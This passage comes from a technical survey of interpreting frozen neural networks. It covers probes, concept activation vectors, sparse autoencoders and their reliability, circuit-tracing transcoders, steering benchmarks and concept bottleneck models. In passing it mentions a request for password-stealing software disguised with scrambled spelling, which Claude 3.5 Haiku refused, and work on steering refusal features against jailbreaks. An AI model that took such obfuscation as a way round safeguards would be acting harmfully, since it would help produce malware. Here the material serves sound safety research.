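A probe's high score needs to be compared with a baseline, because the probe may have memorised the labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 activations per layer, enough for a linear classifier to fit any labels on up to 769 examples, unless the examples line up in a special way. Testing on new examples removes most of this problem. Researchers also train the same probe on a control task, in which each word has an arbitrary but fixed label. If the probe does nearly as well on the control task, its accuracy on the real task reflects its capacity to memorise more than anything the network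 has learned.

Probes also can't show whether a concept is localised. In the rotated AlexNet layer, a probe with weights Qw gives the same outputs as a probe with weights w in the original layer, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. The rotation therefore doesn't change the best possible probe's accuracy, even though it lowers Network Dissection's measure by 80 per cent.

### Concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the probe to examine whether a concept affects a network's outputs. For example, it can measure whether the direction for "striped" affects how strongly an image network predicts "zebra".

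The researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector. For each zebra picture, the researcher next computes the gradient of the zebra score s with respect to the layer's activations and takes the product

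S = ∇s(h)·v.

If S is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

With two activations, let v = (0.6, 0.8). A picture whose gradient is (0.5, 0.1) gives S = 0.38, and one whose gradient is (−0.8, 0.3) gives S = −0.24. The score is the fraction of pictures with positive S, so if 80 of 100 zebra pictures give positive values, the score is 0.8. A meaningless direction can also score 0.8, so researchers repeat the procedure with many random sets of pictures and check whether the striped set's score differs clearly from theirs.

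The method needs only a modest set of examples, and users can choose their own concepts. Some builders later used such vectors to add a concept bottleneck to a finished network. But the score doesn't depend on the size of the slope, so a slope of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.38, and a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. The direction v also depends on the examples. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, v may point partly towards fabric.

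### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Probes and TCAV can find only concepts that somebody has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder builds its own dictionary. The frozen model processes a large body of text, and its activations x at one layer become the training data for a separate network with two parts:

- the encoder, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), which turns x into a much longer list z;
- the decoder, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec, which tries to rebuild x from that list.

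Training minimises the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Training adjusts only the two matrices and the two offsets. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original layer, and researchers call this direction, together with its activation zᵢ, a feature. A common variant, TopK, drops the sum and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

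Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one layer takes a modest amount of computation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Each SAE had 73,728 features, 32 times the number of activations in the layer, and training on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one GPU. More ambitious tools need much more computation. According to Barez and colleagues, cross-layer transcoders, which describe a model's computation across all its layers, take about 3,844 hours on newer GPUs for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

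Researchers typically name a feature by giving a language model passages that strongly activate the feature and having the model write a short description. Another model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score.

The first results came in 2023, when researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal language in small language models. By mid-2024, developers had applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, showing that readable features exist in large models. Later studies compared the features with plain neurons, random directions and features from another training run.

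SAE features overlapped less between parts of speech than neurons did. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) listed the 80 most active neurons in Gemma-2-2B for each of four parts of speech. About 38 per cent appeared on all four lists, compared with 18 per cent for the most active features of an SAE that had about 16,000 in total.

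They also measured how differently each unit responds to different concepts, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions of activations) to 1 (completely separate distributions). For 14 topic categories, the average was 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for the same SAE and 0.680 for an SAE with about 65,000 features. The SAEs scored higher than neurons on all five datasets, though the gain was smaller for emotions. The measure may favour SAEs somewhat, because any unit that responds to only one of the concepts scores 1, and this is more likely for a feature that rarely activates.

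The better separation helped the researchers remove a target concept selectively when they weakened activations according to how closely each matched the concept. With this method, using SAE features was more selective than using neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers switched units off completely, using SAE features was more selective in only 19 of 40.

### Autoencoders with random parts

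In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right directions. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features and sparsity setting.

When all 3,200 true directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE reconstructed about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them matched only 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four kinds reconstructed 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent. The SAEs found the common directions but missed nearly all the rare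 ones, so they may also miss many of a language model's rarer concepts.

For Gemma-2-2B nobody knows the true directions, so the team compared normal SAEs with handicapped ones. In one version, the decoder kept its random starting directions throughout training. In another, the encoder kept its random starting weights, which largely fixes the inputs that activate each feature. The scores below come from two SAE designs with 160 or more active features per token:

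| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at recognising a concept from one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for changing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Trained and random sparse autoencoders scored about the same on concept recognition. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Fully trained autoencoders were still clearly better at reconstruction and fact editing.

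The closest match to a fully trained SAE came from a milder constraint, which let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) This version reconstructed 79 per cent of the variance and scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Edits made with it worked as well as or better than edits made with a fully trained SAE.

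However, these directions are only partly random, because the constraint lets each one turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point. If 73,728 random starting directions are spread evenly over a 2,304-dimensional space, the nearest one to a given concept has a cosine of roughly 0.09 with it, an angle of about 85 degrees. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the concept can raise the cosine to about 0.67. Much of the dictionary's usefulness could come from such turns.

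Korznikov and colleagues describe the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method. But the results undermine any claim that rests only on a good interpretability score or a matching feature. Researchers could support such claims better by showing how far the trained SAE beats these baselines.

### Repeating the training

Two SAEs trained on the same network often find different features, which is evidence against the features being natural parts of the network. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Barez and colleagues report that the overlap is often below 50 per cent, and that frequent and clearly meaningful features are the most likely to recur.

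In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. They paired each feature of a smaller run with one feature of a 500-million-token run, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. Under their strict test, both pairings had to agree and both cosines had to reach 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

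| SAE | Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the full run, so two SAEs can reconstruct their inputs almost equally well with largely different features. Agreement between the pairings can also be misleading. In one pair with moderately similar directions, the smaller run's feature responded to medical words, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. These figures measure the effect of using less data, not how much two full-size runs would differ.

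*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, November 2026) directly varied the random starting weights, training three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70m, a small language model, using a billion tokens. With 64 active features per token, 64 per cent of features had a close match in both other runs. This fell to 56 per cent with 128 active features and 3 per cent with 256. At 256, most features had almost stopped activating, but even among those still in regular use, only about 16 per cent were stable. All the runs saw the data in the same order, which probably made matches more likely.

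The repeatability of SAEs therefore depends heavily on the settings and improves with longer training. Lim and colleagues also showed that users can estimate repeatability from a single run. Features whose directions have close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur, contrary to the researchers' expectations. A classifier using this and five other simple measurements ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time.

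*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial defence. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of that study, the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. Different SAEs may therefore describe the same subspace with different axes. In three dimensions, for example, the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the three axes, so it would fail a 0.7 test against all of them, even though the axes together can reproduce it exactly.

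This defence supports claims about groups of features better than claims about single features. If the axes within a subspace vary between runs, we can't say that any one of them is where the network represents a concept. Barez and colleagues recommend treating an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition among several, and reporting the features' stability alongside reconstruction error. Checking stability directly requires training several SAEs instead of one.

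### Fixed slots outside the network

As another response, *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves some features of an SAE for named concepts and trains them with labels, rather than waiting for the right features to appear. If this works, users can have one feature per concept without rebuilding the network.

The team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 invented biographies, each with six facts such as a person's birth city, university and employer, and then froze it. The SAE had 10,000 free features and six slots, one for each kind of fact. It trained first on reconstruction alone, after which the team added three terms to the loss:

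- an alignment term, which rewards the slot for the kind of fact in the question for being the most active;
- a separation term, which penalises correlations between slots and free features;
- an answer term, which rewards slots whose activations help to predict the answer.

At layer 6 of 12, the correct slot was the most active for every test question and for 91 per cent of questions with wordings absent from training. At the input end of the network the method largely failed, with the correct slot most active for 24 per cent of the test questions.

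The slots also gave some control over GPT-2's answers. The team added a slot's decoder direction to the model's activations to switch the answer to that slot's kind of fact. When asked for one person's date of birth, the model normally gave the date, but it answered "Wesleyan University" after the team amplified the university slot. At the best strength, 84.7 per cent of swaps produced the correct new fact about the person in question, according to the results tables, though the abstract gives 94.8 per cent. The success rate fell to 23 per cent at five times the best strength.

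An ordinary SAE on the same activations spread each kind of fact over hundreds or thousands of features. For AlignSAE, the count was about one, but it covers only the six slots, so it would not include any features among the 10,000 free ones that also carry information about the same fact.

AlignSAE shows that a layer of named slots can be added outside a frozen network without changing its ordinary answers. It doesn't show that GPT-2 itself keeps each kind of fact in one place. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one mapping comes from their training objective and need not reflect the model's own structure. The slots also need labels, as a built-in concept layer does. The main tests covered at most 20 concepts in a small model fine-tuned on the same artificial facts, so they provide little evidence about a large model with thousands of overlapping concepts.

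### What observation cannot show

A network can contain information that it never uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the next layer computes only 3h₁. If h₂ records the brightness of a picture, a probe can read brightness perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ has no effect on the output.

The AlignSAE experiments show how far reading and control can come apart in practice. Yang and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time and measured both:

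| Version | Correct slot most active, new wordings | Successful swaps | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% | 2 |
| No alignment term | 17% | 5% | 0.1 |
| No separation term | 69% | 5% | 10 |
| No answer term | 17% | 72% | 100 |

Guessing would pick the correct slot 17 per cent of the time. Without the separation term, the slots still identified most questions correctly but gave almost no control over the answer. Without the answer term, the slots were useless for identifying questions, but a very strong push along their directions often changed the answer as intended.

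The team found a similar gap with a linear probe, on questions that combine two facts, such as who is the classmate of someone's mentor. The probe identified the relation being asked about almost perfectly, but shifting the activations along the probe's weights changed answers less reliably than using the AlignSAE slots. The model may still use the relation, because the direction that best separates examples may differ from the direction that affects later layers.

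Labels for SAE features have the same weakness. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a description based on activating passages covers when a feature is active, not what effect it has. They examined the weights instead, multiplying each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into next-token scores, to find which tokens the feature directly promotes. By their thresholds, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "frozen", "ice" and "refrigerator".

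To check these predictions, Liu and Deng switched off features one at a time in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each feature with a comparison feature of matched strength that was active at the same point in the text but had no coherent group of tokens. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, removing the first feature changed the score of its predicted token more than removing the comparison feature did. The weights therefore predict a real effect for the minority of features that have a coherent group of tokens. The other features may still matter, for example by changing which earlier words the next layer attends to, but a list of promoted tokens would not reveal this.

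An unsuccessful search also can't prove that a concept is absent. Network Dissection can't identify concepts missing from the Broden dataset, a linear probe can miss a concept stored in a non-linear form, and an SAE can miss rare directions. A researcher who finds no unit for "forged document" in a frozen model therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't distinguish forged documents from genuine ones.

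## Substitution and intervention tests on frozen networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct most of a layer's activity and still omit information that later layers use. To test for this, researchers replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the frozen network as usual. If the reconstruction keeps everything those layers use, the predictions stay the same. Otherwise, the model's loss usually rises, and this increase is called the substitution loss.

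Reconstruction error can't replace this test, because it weights two errors of the same size equally even if one has no effect on later layers and the other changes the next word. Another reason for caution is that, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, often scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability as SAEs trained on finished models.

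### Loss recovered and its equivalent in compute

Many papers convert the substitution loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_reconstructed is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and L_ablated is its loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 per cent, and one no better than zeros scores 0 per cent.

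Suppose a network's loss is 2.0 nats originally, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12 after ablation. The loss recovered is (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0), or 98 per cent. But the perplexity rises from 7.4 to 9.0, a factor of e^0.2, or 22 per cent.

The percentage looks good because ablation raises the loss so much. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the ablated model is worse than guessing. With a gentler ablation that raised the loss to 4 nats, the same reconstruction would score 90 per cent.

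A more informative comparison asks how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Assume, purely for illustration, that loss falls in proportion to compute to the power 0.06. The reconstructed model then matches one trained with

(2.0/2.2)^(1/0.06) ≈ 0.20

of the original compute, or about a fifth. The answer depends heavily on the exponent: 0.05 gives 15 per cent and 0.1 gives 39 per cent. A real estimate therefore needs a scaling curve measured on the same family of models.

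Average loss can also stay the same when individual predictions change, because the effects of the changes can cancel out. Suppose two next tokens are equally common in some context, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reconstruction swaps these probabilities, the average loss stays the same and the loss recovered is 100 per cent. Researchers can detect the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which compares the original probabilities p with the new ones q and is 0.08 nats in this example.

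### The measurement on GPT-4

The best-known compute estimate comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

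Larger SAEs did better, but size alone might not remove the error. The team's scaling formulas fitted much better when they included an error that remains at any SAE size. Larger language models also needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggested that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

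The tenfold figure covers a substitution at one layer. It doesn't measure how much performance would remain if the explanation replaced computation throughout the network, which is a harder test.

### Replacing the computation

An SAE describes the activations at one point without explaining how the network computed them. Transcoders are meant to explain a step of the computation. In a transformer, attention blocks alternate with MLP blocks, which contain the neurons and process each position in the text separately. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a large set of rarely active features, so it can replace the block.

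At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. If aₖ lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, the predicted output of the MLP block in layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ,

where each W is a matrix of learned weights. Training penalises both the errors in these predictions and the number and strength of active features.

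A "replacement model" swaps every MLP block for its transcoder's prediction. Attention still works normally, but each layer's input now contains the errors of earlier layers. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excluded easy words, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

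Reconstruction was harder for a more capable model. The normalised reconstruction error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 21.7 per cent, even with 30 million features in total and 235 active per token.

### Error terms and frozen attention

A replacement model that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP block's true output y and the replacement's prediction ŷ, and add that difference to the prediction. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run.

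With the error terms added, the corrected version reproduces the original's outputs exactly whether or not the features are right, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y for any transcoder prediction ŷ. Even a transcoder that predicted only zeros would match. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on how much the error terms contribute.

The team displays each explanation as a graph that links the words of the prompt, through active features, to the output. Error terms appear as nodes without inputs, so influence can't be traced back past them. In the graph for one example prompt, features and words, rather than errors, accounted for 80 per cent of the inputs to the important nodes. Only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because a single error node on a path is enough to end the trace. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78 and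 37 per cent.

Errors are worst on unusual inputs. In one example, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. A safety investigator would especially want an explanation in a case like this.

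Fixing the attention patterns creates a different gap, because the graph then omits why attention selected a particular word. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention selected that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose option B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

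Interventions test whether the links in a graph correspond to the original model's own mechanism. Across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The team also made the same change in both the corrected version and the original model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects a few layers away than for long chains of computation.

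### Interference weights

Each graph covers only one prompt. A description of the whole network would list how strongly each feature directly affects every other feature and each output, whatever the prompt. Researchers can calculate these direct effects, called virtual weights, by multiplying the matrices that lie between two features. But the network passes many features through a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, so unrelated features can have large virtual weights between them. Virtual weights that do nothing useful, or do harm, are called interference weights.

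Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction, and expanded the network into 331 million virtual weights. Among these, the largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" to any output links it to "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

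The team measured two properties of each weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that feeds directly into the score of output token j, the effectiveness is

½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the activation of the source, pⱼ is the model's probability for token j, and E is the average over the data.

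The size of a weight alone is misleading because its effectiveness also depends on the token's probability. If a source has an activation of 1 whenever it is present, a weight of 5 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000125 on those occasions. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is 6,400 times as much.

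If most weights were interference, removing them might reveal a small, readable network inside the dense one. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text:

| Virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 | 7.3% |

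Most of the virtual weights are therefore barely needed, but 50 million is still 17 times the original network's parameter count. When the team kept only 1 per cent of them, roughly the size of the original network, performance was much worse.

A better way of ranking the weights probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 per cent were helpful on average, though many of them only very slightly. The team estimated that preserving 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would require 2.4 per cent of the weights, which is still about 8 million for a one-layer model. The estimate ignores how the effects of removing many weights combine.

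Turner and colleagues suspect that the network may still have a sparse description in terms of other building blocks, such as languages or parts of speech instead of single tokens. But their results are a reason not to assume that a dense model is a sparse one with noise added. The researchers also couldn't remove a virtual weight from the original network without affecting others, because all the virtual weights are products of the same few matrices. Some builders avoid this problem by training a sparse model together with bridges that translate its activations into those of a dense one.

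### Steering compared with simpler methods

If a feature represents a concept, amplifying it should bring the concept into the model's output. This use of features is called steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other ways of controlling a model, on 500 concepts at each of two layers in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

To steer, the researchers add a multiple of a direction w to the activations h, giving h + αw. For each concept, they chose the strength α on one set of instructions and tested it on another. A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

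3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three grades is zero. An answer that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
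|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, a very simple method that subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, beat the SAE on both tests. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples almost closed the gap in detection but didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier finding that a readable direction doesn't necessarily control the output.

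The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the supervised methods received 144 examples for each concept while the plain SAE relied on labels written by another model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas, so the labelling explains part of the SAE's poor result.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested how much steering would improve with better feature labels. They matched SAE features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 with user-assigned tags, such as "baseball", on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. For several forums, steering with the matched features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though below prompting. The features worked almost as well when the selection procedure did not directly favour those with strong effects on the output.

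This is good evidence that some SAE features both detect a topic and promote it. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it, so their result doesn't show how often a suitable feature exists.

A feature's effects can also vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in Gemma-2-2B's output scores. Across three kinds of SAE, few features had a consistent effect in one direction. Features associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had orderly effects, but these usually spanned several directions. The effects of features involved in copying or following a rule were mostly scattered.

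When a feature helps to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, the word it promotes depends on the prompt. No fixed push along the feature's direction will therefore produce a particular output, even though the feature may have a clear and important function. A label like "copies the next word" can be correct but of little use for steering.

### Results on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had failed a practical test of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes on the original activations did better than probes on SAE features, and they took little compute. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and parallel work.

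An SAE's features are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information about harmful intent than the activations do. Researchers hoped that a classifier using a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this idea on other difficult classification problems. SAE probes beat standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

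The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments didn't test the main claims about SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not produce a classifier that generalises better than an ordinary probe. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that it would have been acceptable for the SAEs to perform slightly worse than the linear probes, but that the actual gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The team member also cited failures on other tasks, including attempts to make a model forget information, and known faults in SAEs, such as missing features.

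Marks thought a different kind of task was more promising. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. Someone who knows this can find the SAE features related to gender and switch them off, without collecting examples labelled for gender. Marks knew of only one other technique that could work under these conditions, the concept bottleneck. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so this test was easier than it had seemed.

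These results are evidence against using SAEs as detectors more than against interpreting frozen networks in general, because the linear probes that outperformed them also leave the network unchanged. But a probe used only as a classifier labels intent as harmful or not without explaining how the model reached its own answer.

### What steering does to other abilities

Steering can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *AxBench*, stronger steering reduced how well the model followed instructions for every steering method tested. It generally brought more of the concept into the answer when applied in later layers, but in earlier layers this gain reversed once the steering was strong enough.

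*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar trade-off in a safety application. Amplifying features linked to refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), including multi-turn attempts. But performance fell across several benchmarks, even on safe inputs. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAE steering as a research tool, call it "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production.

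Changing an SAE feature doesn't have to add the performance loss that comes from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen calculate the SAE's error e = x − x̂, where x is the original activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. They then change one feature to produce a new reconstruction x̂′, and pass x̂′ + e to the next layer. If they leave the feature unchanged, x̂′ equals x̂ and the model receives exactly its original activations. Any loss of ability therefore comes from the change to the feature, and the operator can switch that change off.

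### The case for leaving the model alone

A developer can use post-hoc interpretation without losing any of this performance, because researchers can run substitutions and interventions on a copy of the model while users continue to receive the original's answers. For example, the substitution that reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute did not affect the people using GPT-4.

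For an unmodified model, the substitution loss measures explanation error. How much that error matters depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers can use an incomplete graph to choose a feature to investigate, then test their hypothesis by intervening on the original model. Marks argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even vague and approximate explanations should already be useful. But a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous mechanism can't ignore what the explanation leaves out, because the mechanism may be there.

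OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which are trained under a constraint, need extra computation every time they run, whether or not anyone examines them. The tenfold figure for GPT-4 describes the performance lost when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, so it doesn't apply when GPT-4 runs normally.

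## Paired comparisons: classifiers with and without a layer of named concepts

Researchers can measure how a layer of named concepts affects accuracy by training one classifier with the layer and another without it. In the main comparisons on images, the effect ranges from a slight gain to a loss of 18 percentage points. Several studies have also found classifiers that keep their accuracy even though their concept units don't match the concepts they are named after.

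### The concept bottleneck model

Some classifiers predict concepts first and then use them to predict the answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trace this approach to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals, which ordinary networks soon overtook in accuracy. The paper applied the approach to modern deep networks, and many variants followed.

A concept bottleneck model uses one function, g, to turn an input x, such as an X-ray, into k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and another, f, to turn those values into the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). Builders can turn an ordinary network into one by resizing one of its layers to k units and training each unit to match one concept.

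Training uses two losses: L_C measures the errors in the concepts and L_Y the errors in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the answers, with the true concept labels as f's input. At test time, f receives g's predictions instead.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's predictions, including their mistakes.
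- Joint training fits both functions together by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets the weight of the concepts.

With λ at zero, joint training ignores the concept labels and produces an ordinary network. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

The first test used 36,369 examples from a study of knee arthritis. The model predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3 through ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) in grades for the knee X-rays and the share of wrong answers for the birds.

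| Model | X-ray error (RMSE) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. On birds, the joint model lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy and the other two lost more than 6.

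The network in the last row is a fairer baseline, because it learns from the same concept labels but doesn't have to base its predictions on the concepts alone. Against this baseline, the joint model's advantage on X-rays shrinks to 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs, and its disadvantage on birds grows to 3.7 points. Some of the bottleneck's apparent benefit on X-rays therefore came from the extra labels.

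Missing information probably explains little of the loss on birds. Koh and colleagues used majority voting to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a complete and correct list would identify the species unless two species shared it. But the independent and sequential models got 3.4 per cent of the concepts wrong, or about four of the 112 per photograph on average, and these errors affect the species prediction.

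Koh and colleagues also sketched why a bottleneck can help. Their analysis assumes that each concept is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise with variance σ_C², and that the answer is a weighted sum of k concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². Excess error is the error above the best possible. With plenty of data, the independent bottleneck's excess error, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

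((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this ratio is 0.1. If the concept labels are much noisier than the answers, with σ_C² = 10, it rises to 0.91 and the advantage nearly disappears. The calculation assumes that the concepts contain everything needed for the answer, so the information bound from the theory section is zero. The X-ray results are consistent with this calculation, since the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data.

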